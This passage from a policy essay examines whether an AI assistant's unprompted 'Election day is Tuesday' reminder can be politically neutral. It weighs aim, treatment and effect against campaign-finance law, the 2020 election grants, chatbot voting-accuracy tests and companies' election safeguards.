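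It isn't obvious which of these rules would cover "Election day is Tuesday". If the line is only a message, a company could send it only to one party's supporters and still meet both conditions for the exemption, as long as it acted independently of the campaigns. If the line is part of a drive, sending it to one side would fail the test of neutral treatment. Even then, losing the exemption might only mean that the company has to report the cost. According to the FEC's *Conducting voter registration and get-out-the-vote drives*, a company may run a drive for the general public that openly supports a candidate, if it doesn't coordinate with a campaign.

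The drive rules are also unclear about one case. Suppose a company favours party A and shows its reminder to every user, and 60 percent of those users are registered with A. The word "directed" suggests that the rule concerns how the company chooses its audience, though the text isn't explicit about this.

Tax law is stricter, but it applies to charities. A charity that intervenes in a political campaign can lose its tax exemption, and the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007) uses 21 invented examples to show what counts as intervention. In one example, which the IRS allows, a charity sets up a voter registration booth at a state fair, with signs that give only its name, the date of the election and notice of the chance to register. Visitors to the fair may well lean towards one party, but who they are isn't a factor in the ruling.

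Suppose an environmental charity telephones voters shortly before an election and asks for their views. If a voter seems to agree with the incumbent, the caller thanks them and hangs up. If the voter seems to agree with the challenger, the caller reminds them of the election and offers a ride to the polls. The IRS prohibits this. Even if the reminder is as bland as the one at the fair, the charity breaks the rule by choosing who hears it.

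An older IRS page, *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, does mention effects, but it prohibits registration activities that "have the effect of favoring a candidate" only where there is "evidence of bias". Under that wording, the booth at the fair would not be prohibited merely because its results were unequal.

### The retreat from effects in discrimination law

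Discrimination law used to offer a stronger precedent for judging a uniform rule by its results. A neutral rule that affects groups unequally is said to have a "disparate impact". Congress added the disparate-impact test from the Duke Power case to the employment statute in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

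The federal government has since turned against this approach. In April 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, including the rule for employers. He argued in it that liability for unequal outcomes nearly forces businesses to consider race and balance their results. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Department of Transportation followed. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers under the 1991 law.

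Voting law has moved in the same direction. In 1982, Congress amended the Voting Rights Act to cover any practice that "results in" a denial of the right to vote because of race, after critics complained that discriminatory intent was too hard to prove. Louisiana later drew a second majority-Black congressional district because a judge had found that its previous map probably violated the amended law. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the new map and held that the law creates liability only when the evidence strongly suggests that a state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

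The Court said that this does not require a finding of intent, but critics see little difference. Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* argues that the decision reduces the amended law to the Constitution's ban on purposeful discrimination, even though Congress wrote "results" into the text. In her dissent, quoted by NOTUS, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that states can now "systematically dilute minority citizens' voting power".

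Effects still count after *Callais*, but as evidence of aim. The Court gives the example of a state whose mapping software produces many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects all of them and can't give a legitimate reason, a court may infer a racial motive. The same kind of inference would apply to an AI company. Suppose its tests show that two versions of a reminder each bring out 2,000 people, but one adds 20 net votes for party A and the other adds 400. If the company picks the second version and can't name any other advantage, the choice suggests a partisan aim.

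In *Callais*, however, the Court repeated that federal law doesn't stop states from drawing districts for partisan advantage, so a party can't use the decision to challenge a map just because it reduces the party's seats.

### Two companies that send the same reminder

Suppose a company with no political purpose sends the 60–40 reminder to all its users. The reminder meets the standards of aim and treatment, but it fails the standard of effect by 400 votes compared with sending no reminder.

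Suppose that another company sends the same reminder to the same people, but its managers have read a forecast of the 400 votes and are delighted. The votes and the treatment of users are identical. The aim is still neutral if the managers would have sent the reminder anyway, because they are then only pleased about a side effect. It is not neutral if they sent the reminder because of the forecast, because they then used their users to help party A.

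Fisher and colleagues object that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent. This may be right for a single election, because both companies would give the same public explanation. Intentions are easier to infer over several elections. On the figures for returning voters, a reminder that brought out 2,000 people would have helped Democrats in 2020, Republicans in 2024 and Democrats again in 2026. A company that sent it in all three years can reasonably say that it did not base its decision on which party would benefit. A company that sent it in 2020 and 2026 but not in 2024 would need to explain why, especially if its own forecasts had been accurate.

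The second company meets Kymlicka's standard more easily than Rawls's, because the public reason for the reminder is still good even if the managers' private reason was partisan. Justification is therefore useful for judging whether anyone may send such a reminder, but it doesn't reliably show whether a particular company is abusing its position.

### The 2020 election grants

The most closely studied offer made on neutral terms and attacked as partisan was a grant programme for local election offices. In 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago non-profit, to help these offices cope with the pandemic. The typical county grant was 81 cents per adult, roughly a tenth of what a local government normally spends on elections. More than 2,500 offices received money that year, according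 to the Movement Advancement Project's *Bans on Private Funding of Election Offices*.

In *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, Lal and Thompson (2024) report that CTCL invited every local election office in the country to apply for a grant and funded every eligible applicant. But Democratic areas applied more often. About 65 percent of counties where Hillary Clinton had won three quarters of the vote in 2016 received a grant, compared with about 30 percent of counties where Trump had won that share.

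Walter (2024), the president of the Capital Research Center and a critic of the grants, told Congress that places Biden won received 75 percent of the grants in Arizona and 90 percent in Wisconsin. Those figures describe who got the money, not how many votes it produced.

Part of the gap in applications came from differences between states and from the larger populations of Democratic counties. Among otherwise similar counties, those where a Democrat ran elections were more likely to apply. Lal and Thompson offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish between. Democratic officials may have expected higher costs, for instance from postal voting, or they may have been more eager to apply and more likely to hear about the grants.

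To estimate the effect on votes, Lal and Thompson compared 924 counties that received grants with 1,670 that did not. A simple comparison of how the two groups changed over time suggests that the grants raised the Democratic share of the vote by 3.26 percentage points. That estimate is badly misleading, because the counties that received grants had been moving towards the Democrats, relative to the others, since long before 2020. They therefore gave more weight to unfunded counties that together had followed the same path as the funded ones in earlier elections, and to the past elections that most resembled 2020. The table shows how the estimates change.

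| Method | Effect on Democratic vote share | Effect on turnout |
|---|---:|---:|
| No weighting | 3.26 points | 0.24 points |
| Weighting elections | 0.36 points | 0.14 points |
| Weighting counties | 0.11 points | −0.03 points |
| Weighting both | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |

Lal and Thompson prefer the estimates in the last row, where neither effect is distinguishable from zero. As a check, they ran the same method on the 2016 election, before any grants existed, and correctly found no significant effect.

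A grant could also help Democrats statewide without changing any county's vote share, by raising turnout in Democratic counties. In a county of a million eligible people that votes 60 to 40 for the Democrats, the 0.14-point rise in turnout would add 1,400 votes and increase the Democrats' margin by 280. The 0.03-point rise would increase it by 60.

Lal and Thompson allowed for this by subtracting their estimated effects from the 2020 results in each funded county. Under two of their three weighted estimates, no state's winner changed. Under the largest, which they consider the least plausible, Trump would have won Georgia and Arizona, but Biden would still have won the presidency.

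The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty, a conservative group, estimated in *Statistical analysis finds CTCL funds increased voter turnout for Joe Biden* that the grants added an average of 41 Biden votes per municipality in Wisconsin and none for Trump. Lal and Thompson, by contrast, found no clear effect on the Democratic share in the state, and turnout about 0.7 points lower than expected in the places with grants. Even if the institute is right, the grants would have had to add 41 votes in each of about 500 municipalities to match Biden's lead of roughly 20,700. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also notes that the effect was too small to swing the state.

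The dispute over aim is harder to settle. Gordon (2021), the couple's lawyer, wrote that the donations supported voting infrastructure during the pandemic, while the complaint to the Federal Election Commission alleged a hidden motive to help Biden. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty's *Finger on the Scale* (2021) pointed out that CTCL's three founders had worked together at an organisation that a *Washington Post* reporter linked to the Democratic Party.

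A founder's former job is weak evidence of a grant's purpose, and how the money was spent is somewhat better evidence. About a third of the money in Wisconsin went to things unlikely to affect turnout, a poor use of it if the purpose was to produce Democratic votes. The commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe the grants broke the law, according to the FEC's *MUR #7854*.

CTCL treated offices equally in sending them all the same invitation, but applying takes time, and Lal and Thompson suspect that offices with few staff were less likely to apply. CTCL also set the maximum grants partly by demographic measures other than population. Paying every office a fixed sum per resident, with no application, would have treated offices more equally. It would also have removed the gap in who received money, much as a reminder that is on by default reaches people who would never have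 asked for it.

So critics had some grounds to question the grants' treatment of different offices, but the grants were probably close to neutral in effect. That did little to make them acceptable. By late 2023, 24 states had banned or restricted private money for election offices, and Lal and Thompson warn that the controversy itself may have led some citizens to doubt the result.

### What equal effects would cost

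The grants' effects were so small that no one had to choose between equal treatment and equal effects, but the 60–40 reminder does force that choice. The reminder reaches 300,000 of A's supporters and 200,000 of B's, so making its effects equal means hiding it from 100,000 of A's supporters. A and B would then each gain 800 votes, and 400 people who would have voted would stay at home.

The company also doesn't know who supports whom. Suppose its software identifies each user's party correctly 80 percent of the time. It would label 280,000 users as A supporters, of whom 40,000 actually support B. To equalize the parties' gains, the company would have to hide the reminder from half of the people with that label, including 20,000 supporters of B. Each party would gain 720 votes, and the number of votes lost by equalizing would rise from 400 to 560.

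| What the company does | Votes added for A | Votes added for B | Total added | Net vote effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shows all users the reminder | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Hides it from a third of A's users, with perfect knowledge | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Hides it from half of those labelled A, with 80% accuracy | 720 | 720 | 1,440 | 0 |
| Shows nobody the reminder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
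| Gets it to every eligible person, including non-users | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The second and third rows would look worse than the first under campaign-finance law. The rules on voter drives forbid withholding help because of a person's politics, even if the purpose is to balance the result. For most people and groups other than corporations, *Voter registration and get-out-the-vote activities* in the Code of Federal Regulations exempts the cost of encouraging people to vote only if nobody first tried to find out which party or candidate they prefer. A company that sorted its users by party would be doing what disqualifies others from that exemption.

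A defender of equal effects can reply that elections matter because they decide who holds power. If 400 votes change the winner, everyone in the region gets a different government, including people who have never used the assistant. The 100,000 people who miss the reminder lose one line of text they could easily find elsewhere, and they keep their right to vote. Unequal treatment can therefore seem a minor complaint compared with a change of government.

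This is a good argument when the tilt is large, well measured and likely to decide the race, but a company will rarely be in that position. If B's supporters respond at 0.6 points and A's at 0.4, the uniform reminder already adds 1,200 votes for each side. A company that looked only at reach and hid the reminder from a third of A's users would treat people unequally and also make the effect less neutral, giving B a net gain of 400 votes.

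Building the system is also dangerous, because software that hides a reminder from A's supporters to balance an election could also be used to steal one. An outside auditor would see only that A's supporters received fewer reminders, and would have to trust the company's estimate of how many they should have received. By contrast, anyone can understand a rule that every user sees the same thing.

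Equal treatment is therefore the better rule for deciding who gets a particular reminder. But a design's effects are still a good reason to choose it over another uniform design. If the tilt is serious, a company could drop the reminder, which would mean 2,000 fewer votes, or try to reach non-users too, perhaps together with other companies. Both options in the table treat A's and B's supporters alike and have no net effect, although the second is exactly neutral only if everyone sees the reminder and both sides respond equally.

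### What Fisher and colleagues mean by "impossible"

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that silence favours the stronger side and that every political topic forces some kind of position. The ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate answer is also a political position.

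A language model learns from text that people wrote and from the judgements of human raters, and both can be slanted. Its answers also vary from one occasion to the next, so a model that is balanced on average may still give a particular user a biased answer.

Most of these arguments are about opinions, and they are convincing there. An assistant that answers a question about abortion has to decide which views to include and how much space to give them. But "Election day is Tuesday" takes no political position. Fisher and colleagues treat questions about voting similarly. When they tested several models, they expected a plain factual answer to 44 questions from official voting websites, with no special technique to keep it neutral. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's models, gave such an answer 89 percent of the time. This kind of test can't detect the 400 votes, because it doesn't measure who votes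 afterwards.

Their remaining arguments are that an action's consequences are uncertain and that nobody can be sure of another person's intent. Both claims are true, but they show only that neutrality is hard to verify. A company can be neutral in aim without being able to prove it, just as a person can be honest without being able to prove it to a stranger.

Fisher and colleagues also concede that neutral justification may be possible for anyone who accepts the values it rests on. Neutral treatment is possible too when the text is fixed. So for a voting reminder, "impossible" applies mainly to neutrality of effect. Even there, it means that the effects are extremely unlikely to balance exactly, not that every reminder has an effect worth worrying about.

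"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer. The assistant can refuse, give related facts without answering the question, present all reasonable views, or give a slanted answer and label it as slanted. Each has drawbacks. Refusing to answer can keep people from learning their rights, and refusing only one side's questions is itself biased. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. A slanted answer still influences people who read the label.

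Another three apply to a system as a whole. "Uniform neutrality" means giving the same response whatever the system knows about the user, which is the same as neutrality of treatment. The 60–40 reminder satisfies it, but the balanced version that hides the reminder from some of A's users does not. "Reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own politics, as ChatGPT did slightly when its memory was on. If an assistant has more users on one side, mirroring everyone would strengthen that side more. The company can also publish the system's known biases, and Fisher and colleagues suggest doing so in a "political nutrition label" modelled on food labels. For a reminder, the label would need to include effects on turnout by party, which no test of the model's answers could measure.

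The last technique, "neutrality through diversity", relies on having many assistants with different biases. Fisher and colleagues define it mathematically as variance in the systems' answers above some threshold. This definition doesn't require the biases to balance, so four assistants ranging from slightly to extremely left-wing could satisfy it. A better measure would also check whether the biases balance, weighted by how many people use each product.

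All eight techniques rely on Raz's view that neutrality comes in degrees. Effects can be more or less neutral even if a perfectly neutral effect never happens, since a net shift of 20 votes is clearly closer to zero than a shift of 400. This answers, for effects, the objection that nobody can approximate something impossible because there is nothing to measure the distance from.

A change that makes the reminder more neutral by one standard can make it less neutral by another. If the company hides the 60–40 reminder from 50,000 of A's supporters, the net effect falls from 400 votes to 200, but the company now treats 50,000 people differently because of their politics, up from zero. At this rate of response, it must hide the reminder from 250 people to remove one vote of tilt. Raz's idea of degrees can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it provides no way to weigh the number of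 people treated unequally against the number of votes.

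## What AI assistants do at elections, and rules they could follow

A company trying to balance aim, treatment and effect had few examples to follow in the 2026 midterms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published election plans, but the voting information they described was for people who asked. There is no public record of an assistant showing all its American users an unprompted notice like "Election day is Tuesday".

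ChatGPT got its voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles election rules with state and local officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), people who asked about registration, deadlines or polling places received this information along with links to official sources. After the polls closed, ChatGPT could show live vote counts from the Associated Press. OpenAI accepted no political advertising and banned using its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate.

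Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a banner that appears on Claude's website when someone asks about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. The banner links to TurboVote, a voter service that Democracy Works runs. It is separate from the answer Claude writes, so a mistake in the answer doesn't affect the link.

ChatGPT and Claude therefore relied on the same organisation. Its data covers elections from Congress to school boards, in places with more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026). An error in that data could mislead users of both assistants, even though the companies compete.

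*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared the companies' plans in June. Google promised direct links to official resources. When Bernard tried election questions, Google's ordinary search page showed no AI-written summary, but Gemini and the search engine's separate AI Mode both answered. Meta's election statement covered advertising and influence campaigns but no safeguards for its assistant, Meta AI. xAI had no clear election policy, and the *San Francisco Standard* had reported that its assistant, Grok, would readily endorse candidates. Any of these companies may have added measures between June and November.

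Estimates of how many people asked differ widely. The 8 percent of adults in Van Green's survey amounts to about 21 million people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm, that chatbots get 650,000 questions about politics a week. At that rate, 21 million people would need about 32 weeks to ask one question each. Either the weekly estimate leaves out many questions about voting, or one of the two figures is far off. No company appears to have published how many people saw its election information or whether they voted afterward.

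### Errors and gaps in the answers

The most detailed test of ChatGPT's voting answers took place before OpenAI added the Democracy Works data. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) examines 402 responses that ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries gave in January and February 2026 to questions about voting, mostly in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. The researchers found no factual errors. A few months earlier, they had found errors in about 7 percent of Google's responses and 8 percent of ChatGPT's.

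Many of the correct answers didn't mention the official source. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4 percent of its responses. The figure was 88.2 percent for questions about the nearest polling place, which ChatGPT couldn't answer without the user's address, and 33.6 percent for everything else. Google's summaries mentioned the official site in 55.6 percent of responses. In early February, Google began replacing the summaries with plain lists of links, and the figure fell to zero. The drop overstates the loss, because the lists still had between one and two links to state government pages on average, but they didn't help readers decide which link to trust.

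ChatGPT also left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, partly because Arizona had at least nine candidates and more people could still enter the race.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested more states and models. In June 2026 they put 15 questions about voting in each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish. In English, 71 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, while 12 percent were wrong or out of date. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89 percent accurate and complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64 percent and Meta's Muse Spark 61 percent. In two of its answers, Muse Spark gave the wrong date for the election itself, 4 November instead of 3 November.

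Recent changes in the law caused many of the other mistakes. In at least one of the two languages, every model gave the outdated answer that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that this was not enough to disqualify a ballot.

Only 55 percent of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 fell to 82 percent and Muse Spark to 38 percent. Most of the decline came from answers that omitted details such as a deadline or an accepted form of identification. People who asked in Spanish were more likely to get an answer they couldn't safely act on, even though everyone had the same product.

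The gap between Spanish and English answers could cancel out a noticeable share of the votes that an assistant's election information adds. In the example region of a million people, about 32,000 would ask an assistant how to vote. Suppose a tenth of them, 3,200 people, ask in Spanish whether they can vote by mail. The models answered that question fully and accurately 42 percent of the time in Spanish and 77 percent of the time in English, so about 1,120 more people would get an incomplete or inaccurate answer than if they had all asked in English. If one in twenty of those 1,120 failed to cast a valid vote as a result, the region would lose 56 votes. In the earlier example, the notice that appears only when people ask added 128.

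Real users may have got better answers than these. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, and they queried every model except Meta's through an API, where Claude's banner doesn't appear. They also finished testing before ChatGPT began using the Democracy Works data.

Another test had much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI was testing how chatbots handle the news. A question about a campaign can involve many claims, any of which might be wrong, while a registration deadline has one right answer on an official page. So a good score on voting procedures doesn't prove that an assistant is reliable about candidates.

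Accuracy can also depend on how someone asks. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state points out that seven other states have a Harrison County, so a resident who leaves out the state's name may get another state's rules. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that MIT researchers are studying such differences but think it is too early to say whether chatbots are systematically biased.

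Some people ask an assistant whom to vote for instead of how to vote. ChatGPT rarely named a candidate in the Princeton experiment, but an assistant can also help a candidate by giving more detail about them than about their rivals. The political scientist Yamil Velez, who worked on the eight-week chatbot experiment, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably benefit more vocal candidates. The tools draw on material from across the internet, and he would prefer them to use a verified database of candidates' positions. But he also thinks critics should consider the alternative, because few voters will spend hours researching the candidates at the county clerk's office.

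The sources that assistants cite for voting procedures are less worrying. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, 60 percent of these citations were to government websites, and no model tended to cite partisan sources.

### What the companies measure and promise

Anthropic tests each model for political bias before releasing it. The test uses pairs of prompts from opposing political positions, such as a request to defend a policy and a request to attack it, and compares the responses. A model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other scores poorly. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 96 percent. The published version has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, and another AI model grades the responses.

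The evaluation OpenAI announced in October 2025 has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five wordings, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering one side more fully than the other.

Both companies count refusing to answer as a fault. Bernard questions whether a refusal is a sign of political bias. A model that refuses to discuss abortion with anyone treats both sides alike, and only comparing responses to paired prompts can distinguish it from a model that refuses one side.

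A high score for even-handedness is weak evidence of what an assistant does at an election, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still endorse someone when a user asks. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) lists how models from five companies scored on Anthropic's test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. xAI, the company without a clear election policy, had the second-highest score.

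Neither evaluation would detect the 400 net votes from the 60–40 reminder, because both grade only the model's answers. A company could show the reminder only to Democrats without lowering its score on either evaluation.

The companies' policy documents also concentrate on opinions. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave, tells it to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The January 2026 version also warns that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This warning addresses dominance, but it covers what people believe and not whether they vote.

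OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version, organised around five values, on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of these values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. OpenAI had already said before the update that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people in a particular direction.

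A voting reminder fits easily with human agency, one of the five values, since it helps people do something they are free not to do. Minimising harm, another of the values, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. If OpenAI had a forecast that a reminder would give one party 400 votes, that consequence would be foreseeable. Whether it counts as harm depends on the baseline, which the value doesn't specify.

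These documents guide the model, while the people who design the app decide whether to show a banner. That distinction may become less clear as assistants take on more tasks. A model that plans someone's week could decide whether to mention the election. The new Model Spec has a section on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. A model that followed it might mention the election to someone who often talks about politics but not to someone who never does. Everyone would have the same model with the same instructions, but most of the reminders would go to people who already follow politics.

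In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Roytburg reports. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. Under its principle of ideological neutrality, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

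The order prohibits only intentional slant, so compliance depends mainly on a company's aim. A company that sent everyone the same reminder for a non-partisan reason would not violate the order, even if the reminder helped one party more. The order also applies only to federal purchases, but a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to meet the requirement for both.

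### Choosing who gets a reminder

A company could only answer questions, let users turn on reminders, or send one notice to everybody. The table applies these rules to the example region, where the assistant reaches 500,000 people and the votes it adds split 60 to 40. Every row assumes a response of 0.4 points, and that one user in ten turns on reminders when given the option. In the last row, the company leaves out a random twentieth of users so that it can measure the notice's effect.

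| Rule | People who see the reminder | Votes added | Net vote effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only when asked | 32,000 | 128 | 26 |
| Users switch reminders on | 50,000 | 200 | 40 |
| One notice to all users | 500,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| One notice to all but a random 5% | 475,000 | 1,900 | 380 |

In every row, the net effect is about a fifth of the votes added, so under these assumptions a company can reduce the tilt only by bringing out fewer voters.

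In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic roughly followed the rule of answering only when asked. This rule is neutral in aim and in treatment as long as the assistant gives everyone equally good answers, but the Spanish results cast doubt on that. Its effect is small, but it produces 1,872 fewer votes than a notice to everyone, and most of the people it misses have little interest in politics.

The company also has to decide what counts as asking. Claude's banner appears when people ask about registration, polling places, dates and ballots. Someone who asks whether their employer has to give them time off on Tuesday may need the same link. A rule that triggers the banner for such questions in English but not in Spanish would treat people unequally, even if it didn't mention politics. The company could check this before an election by asking the same questions in each language and counting how often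 the banner appears.

Letting users switch reminders on respects their wishes more clearly and means the company doesn't decide whom to remind. TurboVote works similarly. Democracy Works counts 13.5 million TurboVote election reminders for the 2026 midterms, although one person can receive several. According to Democracy Works' *TurboVote User Turnout Surged Past National Average in 2024*, people who used the service voted more often than the average American. That doesn't show that the reminders worked, since people who sign up for them probably intended to vote anyway. For the same reason, the 200 votes in the table may be an overestimate.

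A notice to all users reaches people who would never sign up for one. It satisfies neutrality of treatment, and the company can protect its neutrality of aim by publishing the wording and date months in advance. If it announces in January that every user will see "Election day is Tuesday" on the day before the election, it can't quietly cancel the notice when an October forecast suggests that it will help party B. Publishing in advance does nothing for neutrality of effect, because the notice will still help party B.

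The rule also has to specify which elections it covers. A company that sends notices for only some mayoral races could choose the cities where it likes the probable result. Covering every election in the Democracy Works data would prevent that, but users in some places would see several notices a year and might stop reading them. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that the companies' election partnerships tend to focus on major national elections, even though primaries and local races have the same reliability problems.

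The timing of a notice also affects whom it helps. In a state that closes registration weeks before the election, a notice on election day comes too late for people who aren't registered, who are often young or have recently moved. A notice before the registration deadline could help them, but people who are already registered may have forgotten it by election day. Sending both notices, on fixed dates, would serve both groups.

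The company would need an exception for emergencies, such as a flood that closes a polling place. Only people in the affected area need that notice, so the company would have to target it by location, and the area may lean towards one party. The company could tie the exception to an announcement by election officials and send the notice to everyone in the area they name. It would then be following the officials' judgement about who needs the notice.

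A person should write and check any notice of this kind. Muse Spark's wrong election date reached only the researchers who asked, but the same mistake in a notice to every user could keep far more people from voting than a correct notice would lead to vote.

### Checking the effect

Published delivery data would let outsiders check that the company had followed its rule, though it would not change any number in the table. Google's switch from summaries to links shows why this is useful. States United noticed the change only because its researchers happened to be collecting answers at the time. Other kinds of questions still seemed to get summaries. When the researchers asked Google's AI why, its answer cited improving accuracy and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats this as Google's explanation, but a model's answer may not reflect its maker's reasons for changing a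 product.

A dated public record of changes to election features, with the company's reasons, would be better evidence. With that record and daily counts of how often a notice appeared in each state, an outside auditor would have something to test. Daily state totals would reveal little about any individual. The company would have to publish the record during the campaign, because a correction after the election can't help people who have already voted.

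To find out which party gains from a notice, a company would have to withhold it from a random group of users, as Facebook did in 2010. A random choice ignores politics, so it is neutral in treatment. Suppose the notice raises turnout by 0.5 points among one party's supporters and 0.3 points among the other's. To detect that difference as reliably as in the earlier calculations, the company would need to withhold the notice from about a million supporters of each party. On the earlier estimates, two million people are about a twentieth of the adults who open ChatGPT on a typical day. Adjusting for past voting would lower the number needed, while difficulty matching users to voting records would raise it.

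Withholding the notice from two million people would mean about 8,000 fewer votes across the country. The greater harm may be to privacy. To learn who voted, someone has to match users' accounts to voter records, and in many states those records also show party registration. An AI company that did the matching itself would have the list of users' politics it would need to send reminders selectively. An independent research group could do the matching and give the company only totals for each party.

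Listing candidates in random order addresses a separate problem, since it doesn't affect who votes. It is easy to do, but the incomplete lists in the States United test show that it isn't enough. If an assistant names six of nine candidates for governor, a random order is fair to those six but still leaves out the other three. The company should take the complete list from official filings before shuffling it. ChatGPT already has access to ballot information from Democracy Works, so this may not need a new source.

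### Whether to remind people who don't ask

Supporters of active reminders can argue that higher turnout is good whichever party gains from it. Politicians have more reason to listen to groups that vote, and a government has a stronger claim to represent the public when more people took part. If this is right, the 2,000 extra voters in the table count in favour of the notice. Withholding it would avoid a tilt of 400 votes, which would rarely change a result, but 2,000 people who might have voted would stay at home.

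A notice shown to every user also reaches people whom other sources of election information miss. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* notes that people with limited political knowledge are the least likely to use voter guides. Campaigns often skip them too, because contacting an unlikely voter is a poor use of money. An assistant can show them a notice at almost no cost while they are using it for something else.

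The argument from representation is weaker for an assistant's notice than for a reminder that reaches the whole public. Among people who rarely vote, an assistant reaches many of the young but fewer of those with low incomes, so a notice could make voters more representative in age and less representative in income. Higher turnout is still valuable if each additional voter counts equally, but the company can't assume its notice corrects an existing inequality.

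One reason for restraint is that an assistant's election notice may not raise turnout. In Facebook's 2010 experiment, the best estimate was that the message without friends' pictures had no effect on turnout. If an assistant's notice does no better, it still gives people a reason to suspect the company of interfering. Researchers found almost no partisan effect from the 2020 election grants, but many states banned private election funding afterwards. Bernard recalls that Trump threatened Zuckerberg with jail for funding the grants, and expects any election effort by an AI company to be similarly fraught.

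Sending no notice also avoids making it normal for a private company to contact half the electorate just before a vote. Once people expect such messages, a selective one is harder to notice. Election offices, whose officials are accountable to voters, can send reminders themselves. A critic could reply that the company can already reach its users even if it sends nothing, and that a public rule with an outside audit makes secret misuse harder. That reply works only if the company adopts the audit before it sends the notice.

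Until someone measures the response, the case for restraint is stronger, because a notice would predictably arouse suspicion, while its effect on votes is hard to predict. But a company that never sends a notice will never learn whether it works. It could announce a trial in advance and show the notice to only two million people, chosen at random. This would be as informative as showing it to everyone except a random two million. If the notice raised turnout by 0.5 points among one party's supporters and 0.3 points among the other's, the trial would add 5,000 votes for the first party and 3,000 for the second, a net effect of 2,000 votes across the country, or about eight for every million eligible people.
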